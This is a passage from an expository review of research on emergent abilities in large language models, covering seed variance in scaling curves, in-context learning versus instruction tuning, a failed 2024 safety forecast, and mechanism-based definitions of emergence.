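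Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss "an excellent research tool" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found describe models before reinforcement learning.

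### The same model size, trained hundreds of times

Most scaling curves use one training run at each model size. Each run has a random seed, a number that determines its random elements, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a jump might be due to the seed.

They trained small models on two artificial tasks, using 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and must write out the sequence from one to the other. Both tasks test whether a model can handle longer problems than those in its training data. The addition models, for example, were trained on lengths up to 35 and tested at length 40.

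At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer problems and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both generally rose gradually. A curve drawn from one run per size could still jump, because one run might land in the failing group and the next, at a larger size, in the successful one.

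Suppose, for example, that failed runs always score 5%, and that larger models succeed more often and score higher when they do.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Score if successful | Average over many runs | One developer's runs | Another developer's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 14% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 27% | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 44% | 70% | 70% |
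| 8 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 80% | 80% |

Using the same method, the first developer sees a jump from 5% to 70% and the second sees steady improvement. If the results are independent, about 54% of developers would see one clean jump from failure to success, 4% would succeed at every size, and 39% would see at least one larger model fail after a smaller one succeeded.

This offers another explanation for the tasks that Wei cited, on which performance gets worse over several sizes before it improves. In the counting experiment, average accuracy fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues made the models wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, and the drop in the average came from a lower chance that a run would succeed.

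The groups did not come from exact match alone. Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous metric that still reflects a single bad mistake. The addition runs remained in two groups, as did the counting runs at some sizes, though the counting failures were more spread out.

One change was abrupt even across hundreds of seeds. Highly successful runs first appeared when models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer (components that let a model relate one token to others). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs did not succeed until models were larger still. A jump in a single-run curve may therefore occur well above the minimum size at which a model can learn the skill.

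They found a similar split in a grammar task, where a model turns statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, the model has to move the main auxiliary verb, "does", rather than the first one, "doesn't". The question examples in training fit either rule. With six layers and one particular mix of training sentences, most of the 80 runs applied the correct rule every time, while some always moved the first auxiliary verb. The two groups of runs followed different rules, so it is hard to describe the failures as near misses.

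### Does this happen in larger language models?

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. In the main experiments they did this 80 times for each setting.

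When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or higher. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs already scored around chance or better at 10%.

The runs that scored near zero on this four-option test did worse than guessing because they failed to produce answers in the required format. Many of the "successful" runs had learned little more than that format. The experiment shows that the random seed can determine whether a model relearns how to take the test, but it is much weaker evidence about whether models acquire knowledge of law or physics suddenly.

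The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single group (p < 0.001). Yet the training losses of the same runs formed one smooth group. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding that loss determines performance. They trained only one model in each configuration, and near a threshold, other seeds might have produced models with similar loss but quite different scores. The split also fits the forecasting results for Delphi, where errors tripled when most model sizes had only one run.

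### What averages can hide

Sun and Wang (2025) studied two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Studying many models at once may help with the problem of unlucky seeds, and the result is good evidence against a universal size at which all language models acquire an ability. But it can't settle whether sharp transitions occur within a single model family.

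Different developers use different text and training methods, so their models would cross a given loss threshold at different sizes. If ten model families each jumped from 0 to 100% at a different size, and each had a model at every size, their average would climb in ten small steps. With more families, the average would look smooth even though no family improved gradually. A mixed collection can also show a jump that scale didn't cause, if the larger models happen to be newer and have better training data. To test for a jump, researchers need a series of models that differ only in scale, with several seeds at each size.

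Averaging over questions causes a similar problem. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Wu and Lo sorted test questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose. On easy ones, it rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The early trends canceled out, so the overall score stayed flat, then rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again. A flat average can therefore hide changes that a forecaster could use, even when the metric is continuous and the test has thousands of questions.

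## Are these abilities only in-context learning, and what should count as emergent?

Many of the tests that showed jumps put solved examples in the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, for instance, the model saw two worked problems before each new one. Researchers in Germany and Britain have argued that this makes the results ambiguous under any metric, because a high score could mean either that the model can do arithmetic or that it is good at following examples.

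### Help from the prompt

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. A user can get around this through in-context learning, by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. After "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a capable base model will probably continue with "maison". Instruction tuning, unlike in-context learning, changes the model's weights. Developers train the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, and users can then just ask for a translation.

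Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tried to separate a model's abilities from these aids in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (preprint 2023, ACL 2024). If following examples is one general skill that improves with model size, larger models would do better on any task that comes with examples. A researcher who plotted a hundred such tasks might then count a hundred new abilities instead of one. Instruction-tuned models raise a similar doubt, because they may use the same skill when they read an instruction.

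According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mostly requires memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests command of linguistic form. Lu and colleagues concluded that the abilities that looked like reasoning depended on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improved scores without producing real reasoning.

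This argument is independent of the one about metrics. In-context learning might appear abruptly at some model size, in which case the jumps would be real but would all reflect a single skill. Or every ability might improve gradually under a fair metric without depending on in-context learning.

How much the argument explains depends on what the examples in the prompt do. Two worked sums can show a model what kind of answer the user wants, but they hardly contain enough information to teach addition. If the examples mainly identify the task, the model must have learned to add during pretraining, and "only in-context learning" describes how users bring out the ability without explaining where it came from. Researchers disagree about what the examples do. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) cites evidence that in-context learning is largely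 a matter of identifying the task, but also work suggesting that models can use it to solve tasks absent from their pretraining data.

Removing the examples also makes the test harder for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested. Without them, a base model may fail because the prompt doesn't make the task clear.

### What does instruction tuning add?

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, who had all worked on the earlier study, asked in a follow-up whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or mainly helps it understand requests. They tuned 90 models, starting from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and from Mistral 7B. They then compared the tuned models, which were given no examples in the prompt, with base models that were.

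These are some of the average scores for Llama 2 13B, in percent:

| Task | Random guessing | Base model, no examples | Base model with examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations (SocialIQA) | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | open answers | 1 | 58 | 51 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 19 | 29 | 27 |
| Tracking seven objects as they change places | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
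| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 |

On the first four tasks, the tuned model did about as well as the base model with examples, or slightly worse. Both failed to track the objects. The tuned model did far better on SNLI, but its tuning data included SNLI examples. Across about 20 tasks, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between the two sets of scores, and it held for the other models too.

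Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write its own worked examples before answering. When they gave those examples to the base model, its GSM8K score rose from about 1% to 52%. So the tuned model could produce the kind of help the base model needed, but they acknowledged that this does not prove the tuned model used its own examples.

Harder prompts affected both base and instruction-tuned models. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues translated the SocialIQA prompts into Scottish Gaelic, all the Llama 2 13B variants fell to around chance. Replacing informative labels such as "premise" with "input 1" also generally lowered scores. The researchers concluded that instruction-tuned models, like base models, extrapolate from their pretraining data and have the same basic limits.

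The correlation is weaker support for this than it may seem. It is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If a base model scored 10%, 20% and 30% on three tasks and the tuned version scored 60%, 70% and 80%, the rank correlation would be perfect, even though every score rose by 50 percentage points. Tasks also differ in how easy they are to guess. Two models that guessed at random would both score about 14% on a seven-option task, 33% on a three-option task and 50% on a two-option task, so their raw scores would correlate even though neither could do the tasks. And since each tuned model started as the base model, we should expect some resemblance whether or not tuning adds abilities.

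The results on the six tasks that least resembled the tuning data are more informative. The tuned Llama 2 13B did not clearly solve any of these tasks that the base model had failed when given examples. This is reasonable evidence that a modest amount of instruction tuning (one pass over 20,000 examples) mostly makes existing skills easier to use. It is weak evidence about much larger models, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and some of the jumps in the 2022 paper came at around 100 billion.

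One result also conflicts with the general claim that base models need examples for complex tasks. The base version of Mistral 7B solved 30% of the GSM8K problems without any examples. Its pretraining data may have included similar problems, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues could not check because the model's developers had not published the data.

### Why do larger models learn better from examples?

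Even if in-context learning accounts for most of the reported abilities, that doesn't explain why larger models are better at it. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which a team that included Jason Wei reversed the labels in a prompt's examples, so that a positive review, for instance, would be marked negative. Small models tended to stick to the labels' usual meanings, while larger ones followed the reversed labels when given enough examples. Larger models were also better at learning from examples that used arbitrary symbols in place of the labels, and only the largest beat chance on a classification task that used lists of numbers.

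The language-adaptation study by Elhady and colleagues suggests that other abilities depend on in-context learning. To measure in-context learning separately, they wrote seven tasks that a model had to work out from examples alone, such as finding the largest number in a list. Models trained without English lost nearly all of this skill within 2,000 training steps, while those whose training data included 20% English kept over 94% of it. The loss came well before a gap in benchmark scores became visible between the two groups.

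This supports Lu and colleagues' account of what the abilities depend on, but it does not make the jumps less puzzling. If many abilities depend on in-context learning, a sudden improvement in it could produce jumps on many tasks at once. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) summarizes the Lu study as attributing the abilities to a predictable improvement in in-context learning. But the evidence on predictability is mixed. Hu and colleagues found accelerated emergence, in which performance improves faster than their scaling law predicted, on tasks that test in-context learning.

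### A failed forecast

The universities drew much broader conclusions from the study. The University of Bath (2024) announced that language models trained on ever larger datasets would remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It expected larger models to follow detailed prompts better, but said they were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, said that the fear of a model doing something unexpected, innovative and dangerous was not valid.

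The German announcement was more cautious. The headline of TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) described independent, complex thinking as "not (yet) possible". Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, said the results showed a lack of evidence for the complex thinking skills that people associated with particular threats, but did not mean that AI posed no threat at all.

The Bath statement was wrong as a forecast of what language models would be able to do. Berti and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI's o1 scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4o. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) introduces students to models that reason, write and run code, search the web and interact with other models.

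These newer models differ from earlier ones in training as well as size. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for successful answers or useful behavior. Lu and colleagues did not test such models. In one experiment that Berti and colleagues review, researchers rewarded models both for correct answers and for longer responses with explicit steps. The models began to backtrack, check their work and try alternative approaches. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, these behaviors appeared in just one of the combinations of model and subject they tried.

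So growth in pretraining alone might not have been enough to give the models complex reasoning skills, and a narrow reading of the Bath forecast could still be correct. But the assurance about safety also assumed that developers would not find another way to give the models those skills, which the experiments did not test.

The failed forecast does not refute the original criticism of the tests. A 2026 model's ability to reason well does not show whether GPT-3's earlier scores came from arithmetic, from following examples or from both. Berti and colleagues question the relevance of the Lu study because later models score so highly. That is a good reason not to apply the study's conclusions to those models, but anyone interpreting the 2022 results still has to account for this confound.

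### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides use the wrong criteria for emergence. They point out that emergence in physics does not require a sudden change or a surprised observer. A full description of a fluid would list the position and momentum of every molecule, but engineers can predict its flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Those quantities are emergent because they allow a shorter description that works without the molecular details.

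By this standard, no scaling curve can show that an ability is emergent, because a jump in the curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The fluid description does not depend on a jump. And a computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its output emergent.

For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues ask for a small set of internal variables that explain and predict the behavior without reference to individual weights. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

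- adding more of the same components produces a new organization with a simpler description
- the system changes rapidly into a new organization, as in a phase transition
- the model forms compressed representations and uses them
- it discovers a set of basic elements from which it can build up more complex patterns
- abilities acquired on one task help with different tasks

They set a higher bar for language models than for crystals or fluids. Quartz produces electricity under pressure because of interactions among simple atoms, without any training. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a huge body of human writing, so an impressive answer might reflect knowledge that was already in the text, without any simpler organization inside the model.

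Research on induction heads gives an idea of what suitable evidence would look like. These are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, an induction head finds the first "A" and raises the probability of "B". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which Olsson and colleagues watched these heads form during training. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should have a lower loss on the later token.

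The induction heads formed and this measure improved sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that the necessary circuit could fit into a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never developed, and the improvement came earlier in deeper models.

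The rule "find the previous occurrence and copy what followed" is much simpler than a list of weights, and the altered architecture provides causal evidence that the mechanism matters. In-context learning, which Lu and colleagues used to explain away other emergent abilities, is therefore one of the better candidates for emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, at least in this basic form. But predicting repeated text is very different from solving math problems. An abrupt change in the total also doesn't mean that each part changed abruptly. In later controlled experiments, many heads developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

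The mechanism criterion is a good way to judge whether anything new has appeared inside a model, but it is less helpful for anticipating dangerous abilities. A model could learn to break into computer systems through thousands of untidy shortcuts that no simple description captures, and its developers would have just as much reason to want a warning.

### Recent verdicts

In their review, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They point to sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. But some of this evidence doesn't show a sharp transition. For example, they cite Du and colleagues, who found that models' exam scores started to improve late but then rose gradually. Barez and colleagues also leave open which changes in behavior reflect changes in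 the underlying mechanism.

Berti and colleagues reach more than one verdict because they apply different standards. When they discuss scaling curves, they treat transitions that persist under continuous metrics as evidence against the artifact claim. But they also adopt the mechanism criterion, and ask whether a simple circuit tracks an ability, whether altering the circuit changes the behavior, and whether the circuit explains the behavior without the individual weights. Most of the 137 abilities on the 2022 list have not been tested this way. The current version of their survey, which covers papers from 2026, still describes a dispute over whether emergent abilities are authentic or reflect measurement bias.

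Their most relevant example of a mechanism comes from Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied how models complete abstract patterns such as ABA. Some attention heads turn the words into variables, others work out the next variable in the pattern, and a third group turns that variable back into a word. A simple classifier could read the variables from the model's internal activity with over 98% accuracy, even for words it had not seen. The researchers found this arrangement in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, while GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion lacked a robust version of the first step and did poorly on the task. This fits a mechanism that appears with scale, but GPT-2 is also an older family with different training data, so size may not be the cause.

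Bigoulaeva and colleagues are more skeptical, concluding that larger models are better at drawing on their pretraining data and have not developed emergent abilities. They would call an ability emergent only if it went beyond extrapolation from that data, which neither the 2022 definition nor the mechanism criterion requires.

These differences can change whether a particular case counts as emergent. GPT-3's three-digit addition is a standard example of emergence under the 2022 definition. Lu and colleagues would first want to know whether the model could add without being given examples, and Krakauer and colleagues would want to know how it did the addition. OthelloGPT is a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. They did not compare small and large models, so the 2022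 definition does not apply, but Krakauer and colleagues consider it a possible example of emergence. They stop short of accepting it because another study found that the apparent representation might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because there was only weak evidence that OthelloGPT used it to choose moves.
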